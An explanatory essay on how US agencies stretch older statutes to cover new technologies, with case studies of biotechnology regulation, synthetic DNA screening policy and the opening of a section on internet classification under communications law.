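# How agencies apply old statutes to new technologies, and where gaps in oversight open

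## How a statute gives an agency power and how technology outgrows it

In the United States, most day-to-day regulation comes from administrative agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress passes statutes that give these agencies power over particular products, firms or activities. When a new technology appears, there is seldom a law written for it, so agencies apply existing laws, interpreting words such as "drug" or "security" to cover things that the legislators who wrote them had never seen. Agencies have handled biotechnology, the internet and new financial products this way since the 1980s, and more recently artificial intelligence (AI). Often the old law fits well enough that nobody objects. In other cases a court rejects the new interpretation, or the agency never attempts one, and a risk can remain outside every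 agency's authority.

### From statute to agency power

An agency may lawfully act only within its *mandate*, the task and powers that a statute gives it. The Congressional Research Service's primer *Chevron Deference* (2017) lists the usual powers, which are issuing regulations, deciding individual cases, granting licences and punishing violations. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies must proceed, federal courts set aside any action "in excess of statutory jurisdiction, authority, or limitations". Most mandates also apply only when some fact, the *jurisdictional trigger*, brings a product, firm or act under the statute, for instance that a substance is a "drug" or an investment a "security". Without that trigger, the agency cannot act, even if the product is dangerous.

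An agency uses its mandate through four main instruments: rules, guidance, enforcement cases and licences. A rule, or regulation, has the force of law and binds a whole class of firms from then on. Before issuing one, an agency must normally publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them, which can take years. Guidance is a published statement of how the agency reads the law or plans to use its discretion. It is quick to issue and withdraw, but it creates no new obligation, so a firm that ignores it breaks the law only if the statute or a rule already forbade the conduct. In an enforcement case, the agency accuses a particular firm of violating existing law and seeks an order or a penalty. The outcome binds only the parties, but other firms study it for clues to their own position. Where an activity requires a licence, it is unlawful until the agency approves it, and the applicant must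 supply the evidence for approval.

A court may have to decide whether the statute supports the instrument an agency chooses. For four decades, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even where they would have read it differently, a practice called *deference* that the Supreme Court ended in 2024. The *major questions doctrine* restricts agencies instead. Herz (2015) described it as an exception to deference for hugely significant policy questions, but it has since become stricter, and an agency now needs clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance.

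### Conversion and policy drift

A law's effect can change while its text stays the same. In *Drift and conversion* (2015), the political scientists Hacker, Pierson and Thelen distinguish two ways this happens.

*Conversion* means reinterpreting an existing law to serve a new purpose. The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 is an example. Congress passed it to break up business trusts acting "in restraint of trade", but corporations persuaded federal courts that workers who organized a union were also restraining trade, and used the law against labour.

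Michael Herz describes an example closer to technology regulation in a review in the online law journal Jotwell. The Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899 made it unlawful to throw refuse into navigable waters where it might obstruct shipping, unless the Army Corps of Engineers permitted the discharge. For about two-thirds of a century, officials used the Act to protect navigation. After the environmental movement arose, courts and the executive branch converted the same provisions into a system for controlling water pollution. In December 1970 President Nixon created a permit programme under the Act, remarking that its potential for pollution control "has only recently been recognized". The programme never quite took hold, but it was a step towards legislation, and two years later Congress replaced it with a purpose-built programme in the Clean Water Act.

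*Policy drift* occurs when a law's effect shrinks or shifts because the world changes and the law does not, even if no one reads the law differently. Hacker and colleagues give the federal minimum wage as an example. Congress sets it in dollars and does not tie it to inflation, so its value falls whenever prices rise and Congress does not raise it. If prices rise 3 percent a year, a wage floor of $10 an hour buys after ten years only what $7.44 bought at the start. Opponents can therefore weaken the policy by blocking updates, without winning a vote to repeal it.

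On this account, how far a law drifts depends on three things: how sensitive its effects are to circumstances, whether its design encourages updating, and how easily opponents can block an update. Hacker and colleagues are describing deliberate blocking, but coverage erodes in the same way when legislators have not noticed the change. *Litigating Policy Drift*, a later study, treats the Supreme Court as another source of drift, because a ruling that limits an agency's discretion removes one way to keep an old provision current. Conversion is often the only remedy for drift that an agency can apply without Congress, so each limit that courts place on conversion leaves more drift uncorrected.

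### Why agencies reach for old statutes

*Old Statutes, New Problems* (Freeman and Spence, 2014) traces the pressure on agencies to gridlock in Congress. It compares two imaginary legislatures where a minority can block a bill unless a supermajority overrides it. In the first, members' opinions form a single bell curve and the two parties overlap in the middle. In the second, each party clusters near its own pole. A proposal to move policy toward the centre can attract votes in the first legislature. In the second, it is far from what most members of either party want, so the majority keeps it off the agenda or the minority filibusters it. Political scientists use the term "gridlock interval" for the range of policies that a legislature cannot shift in this way.

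Freeman and Spence argue that Congress has moved from the first type toward the second. Moderates made up more than 30 percent of both chambers in 1970 and less than 10 percent at the time of their article. Congress passed the modern Clean Air Act in 1970, filled gaps in it seven years later and revised it again in 1990 to deal with acid rain. In the nearly quarter of a century between that revision and the article, it passed no major environmental statute. Freeman and Spence accept that strong public pressure can still produce a law when the partisan conditions allow, as it did when Congress reformed financial regulation, though only after the damage of the 2008 crisis.

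Agencies face what Freeman and Spence call problems of "fit", in which the terms and tools of an older statute do not match the situation in front of the agency and Congress has given no guidance. One of their examples is the Delaney Clause, which barred the FDA from approving food additives that "induce cancer". The text stayed the same, but better measuring instruments later revealed that many popular additives carry at least a minimal cancer risk, and the FDA struggled to apply an absolute prohibition to risks that small.

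Freeman and Spence's two main cases are the EPA's use of the Clean Air Act to regulate greenhouse gases and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's use of a 1935 power statute to regulate modern electricity markets. They found that officials weighed the wishes of the President and Congress and the risk of losing in court, rather than claiming as much power as they could. The agencies sometimes stretched their jurisdiction, and at other times deliberately narrowed it or moved in small steps. Freeman and Spence broadly approve, because they see agencies as more nimble than Congress and more expert than judges. They also argue that an adaptation that survives in court tends to last, because industry adjusts to it and any later Congress has to start from there. Herz, in his review, calls this a theory of the second-best. The theory also relied on judicial deference, so the events of 2024 have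 weakened its legal half but not its diagnosis of Congress.

Wallach (2013), in *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?*, starts from how officials label a problem. They may see an enforcement problem, where existing law suffices but the agency needs money or will; an interpretive problem, where the statute would suffice under a better reading; or a legislative problem, where no existing law covers the matter and only Congress can help. The labels are contestable, and they matter because the executive branch can deal with the first two kinds of problem alone. Supporters of a new reading will say they are merely applying the law as written, while opponents will accuse them of evading a vote they would lose.

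Wallach notes that many reinterpretations, perhaps most, go unchallenged, and that litigation tends to follow when a new reading leaves particular parties worse off. Some bold readings may escape challenge because nobody has standing, the concrete injury a person needs in order to sue. The Treasury used the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which exists to steady the dollar's exchange rate, to guarantee loans to Mexico in 1995 and money market funds in 2008. No court ever ruled on whether the statute allowed this, apparently because nobody had standing.

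When a case does reach a judge, reliance on old language creates what Wallach calls statutory mismatch. The agency chose the statute because its words can be read to cover the new use, but Congress wrote them for another purpose, and they rarely settle whether the agency has the power it claims. The usual reasons for trusting an agency also don't carry over easily. Its experience is in the old field, and it is judging the extent of its own power. Courts were supposed to defer because Congress had chosen to delegate, but that reasoning is circular if the agency decides how much Congress delegated. Wallach argued that judges in such cases consider the state of Congress, and accept an imperfect fit more readily when they think legislators cannot act. Wallach was interpreting the courts of 2013, and the argument is a poorer guide now that judges ask for clear authorization first.

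### Why gaps last

If one agency's statute does not fit a new technology, another's might. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) describes how Congress often divides a field among several agencies. Having several agencies in a field seems to make neglect less likely, since one could act if another did not.

*Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) separates two choices Congress makes when it grants authority: whether to give it to one agency or several, and whether to cover the whole field or only part of it. Jurisdictions overlap when two agencies have authority over the same matter. When a matter falls between agencies' mandates and none has authority over it, there is *underlap*. Overlap and underlap can be hard to tell apart, because doubt about whether both of two agencies have authority is closely related to doubt about whether either does. Officials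 also respond to one another, so an agency that expects another to do the work may do less itself.

Gersen also suggests that unclear boundaries could help. Congress might leave them vague on purpose so that agencies compete to build expertise and claim jurisdiction. This works only if agencies want more jurisdiction, and the evidence for that is mixed. Some seem to value autonomy more than size, and avoid subjects that will bring controversy or conflict with another agency. Gersen points to cases of "under-reaching": the EPA once insisted that it had no authority over greenhouse gases, and the FDA maintained for many years that it had none over tobacco.

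The legal scholar Buzbee offers a more general explanation of such reluctance, which he calls the "regulatory commons" problem. In the tragedy of the commons, herders who share a pasture each gain by adding another animal, and together they ruin it. Buzbee applies this idea to the pasture's potential regulators rather than its users. When many bodies could address a problem, each has a reason to leave it alone, even when the public widely recognizes the harm. The agency that acts first spends its own budget and faces the lawsuits, while the benefits spread to everyone and no single agency is blamed for inaction. *A Biotechnology "Regulatory Commons" Problem* (Foster and Swiney, 2021) applies the idea to biotechnology, where federal, state and local authority is fragmented and three Hawaiian counties eventually passed their own ordinances.

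Under similar conditions, Gersen predicts a race for territory, while Buzbee predicts neglect. Neglect seems likelier when most of the harm from a risk is still in the future and the industry is well organized, because acting then burdens the agency immediately and gives it few results to show. A *drift gap*, a risk left without effective oversight because of policy drift, can therefore persist for years even when several agencies know about it.

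### Five questions for any reinterpretation

An agency's announcement that existing law applies to a new technology may mean a great deal or very little. Five questions help determine which, and the 1899 refuse law illustrates each one.

1. What is the jurisdictional trigger? Under the 1899 Act it was refuse entering navigable water. A factory's waste pipe met that test and the same factory's chimney did not, although both polluted.

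2. Whom does the law reach? A statute may bind the maker of a product, its seller or its user, and a rule for one can leave the others free. The 1899 Act bound whoever discharged the refuse. It gave the Corps no hold over the company that had designed the process.

3. Does the law act before or after harm? A permit requirement lets officials look first. An enforcement case usually comes once something has gone wrong, which is tolerable for small, repeated harms that money can repair and much less so for a large or irreversible one.

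4. Can the agency demand information, set standards or stop the activity? A statute may grant any of these powers without the others. The grounds for using a power matter as well: the Corps could refuse a permit, but the statutory test concerned damage to anchorage and navigation, which is a poor measure of harm to fish or drinking water.

5. Does any agency have a duty to act? The power to issue permits lay in the 1899 Act for some seventy years before a president built a pollution programme on it.

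The fifth, and the easiest to overlook, is that an agency can have legal authority and do very little with it. In The Regulatory Review's *Legal Adaptive Capacity and How Agencies Respond to Change*, Robert Glicksman and Alejandro Camacho compared how four federal land agencies had prepared for climate change. The Forest Service, whose 1976 statute sets a broad goal of long-term sustainability, had done the most. The National Park Service worked under long-standing interpretations that tied it to preserving historical conditions, which a changing climate may make impossible. The Bureau of Land Management had roughly as much legal room as the Forest Service but had done the least. Its statute permitted action without requiring it, and Glicksman and Camacho suggest that this, along with the agency's culture and resources, may explain part of the difference. A comparison of only four agencies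 cannot isolate the cause.

All five questions are harder to answer for *general-purpose AI*, a model that can do many kinds of task and has no single intended use. They are also harder to answer for the risk of *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's or operator's control and no one can promptly stop or correct it. Many older statutes apply based on a product's purpose or sector, so several may each cover part of what a model does if it drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions, without any statute covering all of it. Such laws are even less suited to loss of control, because the danger can arise on the developer's premises before anyone has sold the model or used it in a way that would trigger a statute.

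## Biotechnology under older product laws, 1986 to today

Biotechnology is a long-running American test of whether old statutes can govern a new technology. Scientists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another in the early 1970s, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued safety guidelines for such experiments. Institutions that took NIH money for this work had to follow the guidelines, but for private companies they were voluntary. By the early 1980s some companies wanted to release engineered bacteria and plants outdoors, and Congress had passed no law on the subject.

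### The 1986 framework

The White House decided that biotechnology did not need a new law. On 26 June 1986 its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the *Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology*, a collection of policy statements from the FDA, the EPA, the Department of Agriculture (USDA), the workplace safety agency OSHA and the NIH. Its premise was that genetic engineering does not create a new kind of danger. A potato with too much natural toxin is harmful whether a breeder or a genetic engineer produced it, so regulators should judge the product and its use rather than the process used to make it. Existing statutes on foods, drugs, pesticides and plant diseases would therefore also cover genetically engineered products.

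Three agencies took on most of the work.

| Agency | Older statute | Jurisdictional trigger | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (1938) | A food, food additive, drug or animal drug | Approves drugs and additives before sale; acts against unsafe food |
| USDA | Federal Plant Pest Act (1957) and Plant Quarantine Act (1912), now merged in the Plant Protection Act (2000) | A possible plant pest | Permits for import, interstate movement and field trials |
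| EPA | Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (1947) | A pesticide | Registration before sale |
| EPA | Toxic Substances Control Act (1976) | A new chemical substance, which the EPA reads to include some engineered microbes | Review before manufacture |

One crop can meet several of these triggers. If a maize plant makes its own insecticide, the EPA reviews the insecticidal protein, the USDA controls the field trials and the FDA considers the grain as food. The FDA has the lightest role. Under a 1992 policy, it treats most engineered crops like any other food, which needs no approval before sale. It invites developers to consult it voluntarily, and developers of the major crops have generally done so.

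Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, observed that OSTP cited no legal authority for the framework when proposing it in 1984, and said only that it would clarify the agencies' policies. The agencies issued almost no new regulations between the proposal and the final version, according to Hoffmann (1989), and the committee meant to coordinate them had no power to supervise or review their work. OSHA concluded in *Biotechnology* (1986) that it needed no new rule because existing standards and the "general duty clause", an employer's broad obligation to keep a workplace free of serious hazards, were enough.

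The 1986 framework adapted half a dozen existing statutes to biotechnology at once. Its great advantage was speed, because agencies that already had staff, laboratories and inspectors could start immediately. But each agency had to find a feature of the new organism that brought it under the agency's own statute, and some of the features they relied on were strange.

### A salmon as an animal drug

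The 1938 Act's definition of a drug includes any article, other than food, intended to affect the structure or function of a person's or animal's body. In 2009 guidance, the FDA explained that engineered DNA inserted into an animal meets this definition because the developer puts it there to change how the animal's body works. On this reading, the DNA is a drug that the animal and all of its descendants receive.

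The best-known engineered animal that the FDA has reviewed under animal-drug law is the AquAdvantage salmon. AquaBounty Technologies, a small American company, gave Atlantic salmon a growth-hormone gene from the Chinook salmon and a genetic switch from the ocean pout, an eel-like fish, so that the salmon reaches market size in roughly half the usual time. The company first approached the FDA in the 1990s. It had to show that the inserted DNA, which the FDA treated as the drug, was safe for the fish and effective, meaning that the salmon grew faster, and that the salmon was safe for people to eat. The FDA approved the salmon in November 2015 on condition that the company raise it in tanks on land. It was the agency's first approval of an engineered animal for food.

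Classifying the DNA as a drug made it illegal to sell the engineered animal until the FDA had seen the evidence. The FDA has no such bar for engineered crops. The approval test was less suited to the case, because drug law protects the patient and the consumer, and the most serious worry about a fast-growing salmon was its effect on wild salmon if it escaped. The FDA considered that risk under a different law, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions.

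Fishing and environmental groups sued on both points. In December 2019 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, upheld the FDA's authority to treat the inserted DNA as an animal drug. In November 2020 he ruled that the agency had not properly examined what would happen if the salmon escaped and established themselves in the wild. He ordered it to redo the analysis but left the approval in force. AquaBounty announced in December 2024 that it was closing its last fish-farming operation for lack of money, but the FDA's interpretation of its authority still stands.

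The FDA has not always used the authority this reading gives it. In 2003 it declined to regulate the GloFish, an aquarium fish with a gene that makes it fluoresce, reasoning that people would not eat it and that it appeared no more dangerous to the environment than an ordinary zebrafish. In 2017 the FDA and the EPA divided responsibility for engineered mosquitoes. The EPA now regulates as pesticides those released to shrink the mosquito population, while the FDA still regulates those meant to stop mosquitoes from carrying a disease. The developer's stated purpose can therefore determine which agency reviews an environmental release and what test it applies.

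### Two grasses

The USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) was the main regulator of engineered plants. Its 1987 rules required permission to move or plant an engineered organism if any of its DNA came from a listed plant pest, or if such a pest was used to insert the DNA. A plant pest is an organism that injures or causes disease in plants.

In practice, this seemingly narrow test covered nearly every engineered crop of the time because of the methods laboratories used. Researchers usually carried new genes into plant cells with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants, and often switched the genes on with a short sequence from the cauliflower mosaic virus. Both the bacterium and the virus are plant pests, so APHIS had jurisdiction even though the finished crop might contain only a harmless fragment of either. If laboratories switched to methods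 that didn't involve plant pests, APHIS would lose that jurisdiction without any change to the rules.

Scotts, the lawn-care company, developed one grass that fell under APHIS's plant-pest rules and another that did not. The regulated grass, developed with Monsanto, was a creeping bentgrass for golf courses. It tolerates glyphosate, the weedkiller sold as Roundup, so that groundskeepers could spray a whole fairway and kill only the weeds. Because the inserted DNA included sequences from plant pests, Scotts needed APHIS's permission for field trials and a formal decision that the grass was not a plant-pest risk before it could sell the seed freely.

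The trials failed to contain the grass. Bentgrass is a perennial with tiny seeds and wind-borne pollen, and it crosses with wild relatives. In 2003 winds carried seed out of a trial area near Madras in central Oregon. EPA scientists reported the next year that pollen from the site had fertilized test plants up to 21 kilometres away. In 2007 Scotts agreed to pay a $500,000 civil penalty for failing to follow the trial conditions. The grass turned up again in 2010 along irrigation canals in eastern Oregon, across the state line from an old trial site in Idaho. Glyphosate, which growers and irrigation managers there commonly used to clear weeds, did not work on it.

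By then the company was also developing a glyphosate-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass, a common lawn species. This time it took the genetic material from other plants and shot it into the cells with a gene gun, a device that fires DNA-coated particles. In September 2010 it asked APHIS whether the rules covered the grass. APHIS replied in July 2011 that they did not, so Scotts could plant it without a permit. The agency's reasons were that neither the grass nor any source of its new DNA was a plant pest, and that Scotts had not used a plant pest to insert the DNA.

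Bluegrass probably spreads the trait through pollen less readily than bentgrass, because it forms much of its seed without fertilization. A regulator might have reviewed both grasses and treated the bluegrass more lightly for that reason. But the legal answer did not depend on how readily the grass spread, and would have been the same for one that spread faster than the bentgrass. Other developers began sending APHIS "Am I Regulated?" letters, and by 2016 the agency had confirmed that about thirty engineered organisms lay outside its rules, including a mushroom that a Pennsylvania State University scientist had edited to brown more slowly.

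The Plant Protection Act also lets USDA regulate noxious weeds, which can include plants that damage crops, waterways or the environment. But the law firm Hogan Lovells explains that APHIS has kept its weed rules separate from its rules for engineered plants, and treats an engineered plant as a noxious weed only if the ordinary version is already one. When APHIS answered Scotts in 2011, it also refused a petition to list the bluegrass as a noxious weed. This is the kind of under-reaching Gersen described, because Congress had granted the authority and the agency chose to leave it largely unused.

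In 2015 Scotts promised not to sell the bentgrass and to help control it for a limited period. APHIS released the grass from federal regulation in January 2017 after concluding that it was unlikely to pose a plant-pest risk. That conclusion was defensible under the plant-pest standard, because a stubborn grass in a canal is a nuisance to farmers and water managers but not a disease or parasite of plants. Local irrigation districts and landowners had to deal with any that remained.

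In a 2013 case about glyphosate-tolerant alfalfa, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that once APHIS finds that a crop is not a plant pest, it has no authority to keep regulating it under the plant-pest provisions, even if the crop may spread its genes to neighbouring farms or increase the use of weedkiller. APHIS has since extended this reasoning to the environmental analysis it used to carry out before releasing a crop. It now maintains that the law never required this analysis, partly because Congress amended NEPA in 2023 to excuse agencies from analysing decisions over which they have no discretion.

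### StarLink: three agencies and no one at the grain elevator

All three agencies had a trigger for reviewing StarLink maize, and the system still failed. Aventis CropScience had given the plant a bacterial gene for an insecticidal protein called Cry9C. In laboratory tests the protein resisted heat and broke down slowly in simulated digestion, as some food allergens do. The EPA therefore registered the maize in 1998 for animal feed and industrial use but not for human food.

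American grain elevators pool harvests from many farms and use the same bins for cattle feed and human food. The EPA made Aventis responsible for keeping StarLink separate, mostly through agreements with growers. The FDA was responsible for keeping unapproved pesticide residues out of food but did not routinely test for this protein. The USDA had stopped regulating the plant once it was satisfied about plant-pest risk. Keeping StarLink out of food therefore depended on the company and its growers, some of whom later said they had not known about the restriction.

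In September 2000 a private laboratory hired by a coalition of campaign groups found StarLink DNA in supermarket taco shells. Companies recalled about 300 products. Aventis gave up the registration within weeks, and the USDA spent millions of dollars buying back contaminated seed. Farmers had planted StarLink on less than 0.5 percent of the country's maize acreage. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention examined 28 people who had apparently had allergic reactions and found no evidence that Cry9C was responsible.

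StarLink is much better evidence of the problems with divided authority than of danger from engineered food, since no one appears to have been hurt. The EPA could set a condition on use, but its expertise and inspectors were in pesticides, not grain handling. The agencies that knew the grain and food trades had no particular duty to enforce an EPA condition, and nobody was monitoring the separation between feed and food. The EPA later said it would no longer approve such crops for feed alone, which removed the need for that separation.

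### The 2020 rule and its undoing

APHIS knew that its plant-pest trigger was becoming outdated. It announced in 2004 that it would revisit the rules and published a proposal in 2008, but did not issue a final rule until May 2020, according to the *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) from the federal court for northern California. APHIS called it the SECURE rule, for Sustainable, Ecological, Consistent, Uniform, Responsible, Efficient.

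Under the new rule, APHIS would assess the plant rather than the source of its DNA. It would review the combination of the species, its new trait and the "mechanism of action", the biochemical means by which the gene produces the trait. If APHIS cleared a combination, later varieties with the same combination were also free from regulation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's SECURE Rule to Regulate Agricultural Biotechnology*. If APHIS could not rule out a plant-pest risk, the developer needed a permit. The rule also exempted plants with certain small changes that a conventional breeder could have achieved, such as a single deletion, and let developers decide whether their plants qualified.

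The two Scotts grasses would have faced the same review under this scheme, which was an improvement, but the review covered only plant-pest risk. The final rule left out the noxious-weed power that the 2008 proposal would have included.

Farm, consumer and environmental groups sued in 2021, arguing that the rule effectively abandoned federal oversight, according to Bloomberg Law's *Genetically Engineered Organism Rule Gets Struck Down by Court* (2024). On 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato agreed in part and found the rule arbitrary and capricious, meaning that the agency had not given adequate reasons for it. Among other failings, APHIS had said for years that it should use its weed authority for engineered plants, then dropped the idea without properly explaining why. The court's later *Order re Mootness* records that the plaintiffs won on their Plant Protection Act claims and that the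 judge cancelled the rule for the future only and sent it back to the agency.

One of the plaintiffs, the National Family Farm Coalition, welcomed the ruling in Organic & Non-GMO Insights' *Victory! Federal Court Strikes Down Lax GMO Rules* (2024) as a defence against letting the agrochemical industry approve its own products. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2024) reported that APHIS announced on 19 December that it would return to its pre-2020 rules. Under those rules, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation* (2026), regulation again depends largely on whether a developer used a plant pest. Developers could no longer declare their own products exempt, but they could again avoid regulation by not using a plant pest, as the bluegrass developer had. APHIS resumed answering "Am I Regulated?" letters on 8 January 2025, according to its page *Court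 Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, and the clearances it had issued under the cancelled rule remained valid.

As of 2026, the old trigger is still in place. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that the USDA planned an interim final rule, "Regaining Lost Efficiencies for Products of Biotechnology". According to APHIS slides from February, the rule would extend clearance of one engineered variety to later ones with the same intended product and reduce USDA oversight of plants the EPA had already registered or permitted. In May, 22 years after first saying that the rules needed revision, APHIS also asked the public how it should regulate in the longer term.

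### How well the framework worked

Defenders of the framework can point to a long record. The USDA has cleared well over a hundred engineered crop varieties, and more than 90 percent of American maize, soybean and cotton acreage now carries engineered traits. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed several hundred studies in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that foods from engineered crops were riskier to health than foods from conventional ones. They also found no conclusive evidence that the crops had damaged the environment, though they described herbicide-resistant weeds as a major agricultural problem. Earlier Academies reports, beginning in 1987, had supported the framework's central premise that engineering itself introduces no unique hazard. Because the agencies began work in 1986 without waiting for a new statute, they were learning from field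 trials years before Congress might have passed a biotechnology bill.

Critics answer that the crops' good safety record is only indirect evidence that the system works. If most engineered crops are harmless, they will be harmless under strict rules or loose ones, so the record doesn't show how the agencies would have handled a dangerous one. Auditors who examined the oversight itself found weaknesses. The USDA's own inspector general reported in 2005 that APHIS did not always know where its authorized field trials were. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted six known unauthorized releases of engineered crops by 2008 and recommended coordinated monitoring of crops after approval. Industry had complaints too. In *Building on 30 Years of Experience to Prepare for the Future of Biotechnology* (2016), the White House conceded that companies,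 especially small ones, found the system hard to navigate, and asked the three agencies to clarify who did what.

The Academies' reports support the defenders less than they may seem to. The 2016 review recommended basing the scrutiny a plant receives on its novelty, its potential hazard and the likely exposure to it. That is the 1986 principle, and the plant-pest trigger applies it poorly. The trigger required years of review for crops whose only connection to a pest was a small piece of viral DNA, but none for a weedkiller-resistant perennial grass made without pest DNA. The agencies had promised to regulate products, but in the most important case for plants they chose which products to review by how they were made.

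A trigger based on legal form is predictable and easy to apply, because a developer can tell from the laboratory notebook whether it applies. A trigger based on risk requires somebody to assess the risk before anyone knows whether the law applies, and the 2020 rule shows how much time and litigation that can take. A form-based trigger works as long as the formal fact it depends on coincides with the danger. In biotechnology that lasted about twenty years, until gene guns and then gene editing let developers modify plants without using plant-pest DNA. Developers had a strong incentive to notice that such plants fell outside the trigger, and the agency had to confirm in writing that they were right.

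### DNA by mail order

The framework covers organisms and finished products but largely misses synthetic DNA, which most biology laboratories now buy. A customer sends a company a genetic sequence as text, and the company makes the molecule and mails it. Some laboratories make their own with a benchtop synthesizer. The danger is that someone could order the pieces of a virus and assemble it. In 2002, researchers at Stony Brook in New York built infectious poliovirus from purchased fragments, working only from the published sequence.

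*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the government's response to the problem. Older laws cover part of it. The select agent regulations, which control a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, cover some complete viral genomes and the DNA for some toxins, and export controls cover certain sequences sent abroad. A 2004 law makes it a crime to synthesize smallpox, and defines the virus as anything with at least 85 percent of its gene sequence. That definition may include vaccinia, the virus used as the smallpox vaccine, and a federal advisory board recommended repealing the law in 2006. That year, a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a 78-letter fragment of smallpox DNA to a house in London. No American law requires DNA sellers to check what an order is for.

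In 2010 the Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance asking sellers of double-stranded DNA to verify customers and compare orders with the sequences of listed agents. In 2023 it extended the guidance to RNA and single-stranded DNA, to fragments of 50 letters or more, and to makers of benchtop synthesizers. The larger companies were screening before the government asked them to, and had formed a consortium with a common protocol. How well screening works is disputed. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which 36 of 38 companies supplied gene-length pieces from which a biologist could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. The consortium objected that filling the orders was not a failure, because the sellers knew they came from reputable researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Both accounts can be right, since the experiment tested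 the screening of disguised sequences more severely than it tested checks on customers. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2026) that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify.

The federal government next tried to use research funding to promote screening. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI treated AI-assisted misuse of biology as a pressing risk. Under that order, OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) set screening standards, and federally funded researchers were to buy only from companies that declared they met them. The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. No replacement came for a year and a half, and Epstein and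 colleagues found that during that time some researchers could not tell which guidelines applied to them. Meanwhile, in October 2025, scientists from Microsoft and several DNA companies showed that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening software missed them. A software patch they helped to develop then caught all but about 3 percent.

The White House issued the replacement, which is considerably stronger, on 5 November 2026. According to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, whereas the 2024 version relied on suppliers' assurances. The health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, who must screen every order of 50 letters or more, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.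 New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organization, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that an offender can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

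The policy applies only to recipients of federal life-science funding, however. A private laboratory, company or individual without such funding can buy from any seller, and a seller with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, reports further objections from biosecurity specialists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that someone could order pieces shorter than 50 letters from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move to verified screening real progress but doubts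 that NIST will have the money for its new duties.

Like the 1976 NIH guidelines, the funding condition binds only recipients of federal money. It is the fastest tool a president has without new legislation, and it can change how suppliers operate when grantees are major customers. But a laboratory's funding source doesn't show how dangerous its work is, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to be a grantee.

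Other governments have made no more progress in practice. Britain's screening guidance of October 2024 is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a binding screening duty on all sellers, with penalties of up to 5 percent of global annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would attach the duty to the sale itself. It would cover anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA, or sells machines that make it, to people in the United States, whoever pays for the research. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules, including a list of dangerous sequences and a way to detect an order split between suppliers. Auditors would send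 sellers test orders at random, and a company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000. Major DNA companies support a law of this kind, partly because companies that screen orders currently compete with companies that don't. By 12 November 2026, neither this bill nor a House counterpart had become law, and NTI was asking for a combined version early in the next Congress.

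## The internet under communications and consumer protection law, 1996 to today

Like biotechnology, the internet had more than one plausible regulator from the start, and problems arose where the authority of two of them met. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees telephone, radio and cable companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues dishonest and harmful conduct by almost any kind of business, but it may not regulate "common carriers", companies such as railways and telephone networks that must serve everyone on fair terms. So when the FCC decided whether broadband was a common-carrier service, it also decided whether the FTC could police it.

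### Two definitions from the dial-up era

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 sorts services into two categories. A "telecommunications service" carries information of the customer's choice between points of the customer's choice, "without change in the form or content". An "information service" offers the capability to store, retrieve, process or otherwise handle information "via telecommunications". A company that sells a telecommunications service is a common carrier under Title II of the Communications Act, so it must charge reasonable rates, treat customers alike and let other networks connect to its own. A company that sells only information services has none of these duties. Most of the FCC's power over a network therefore depends on how the service is classified.

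These definitions suited the internet of the time. In the late 1990s more than 90 percent of online households used dial-up, in which the telephone company carried a call to a separate internet provider, which connected the caller to the web. The Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), the appeals court ruling that later settled the matter, recounts that in 1998 the FCC classified internet access as an information service. The agency classified DSL, a fast data connection over telephone wires, as a telecommunications service because the telephone company was selling only the line. Then cable companies began selling the line and the access together, and the Act did not specify how to classify the combination.

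### From 2002 to 2024

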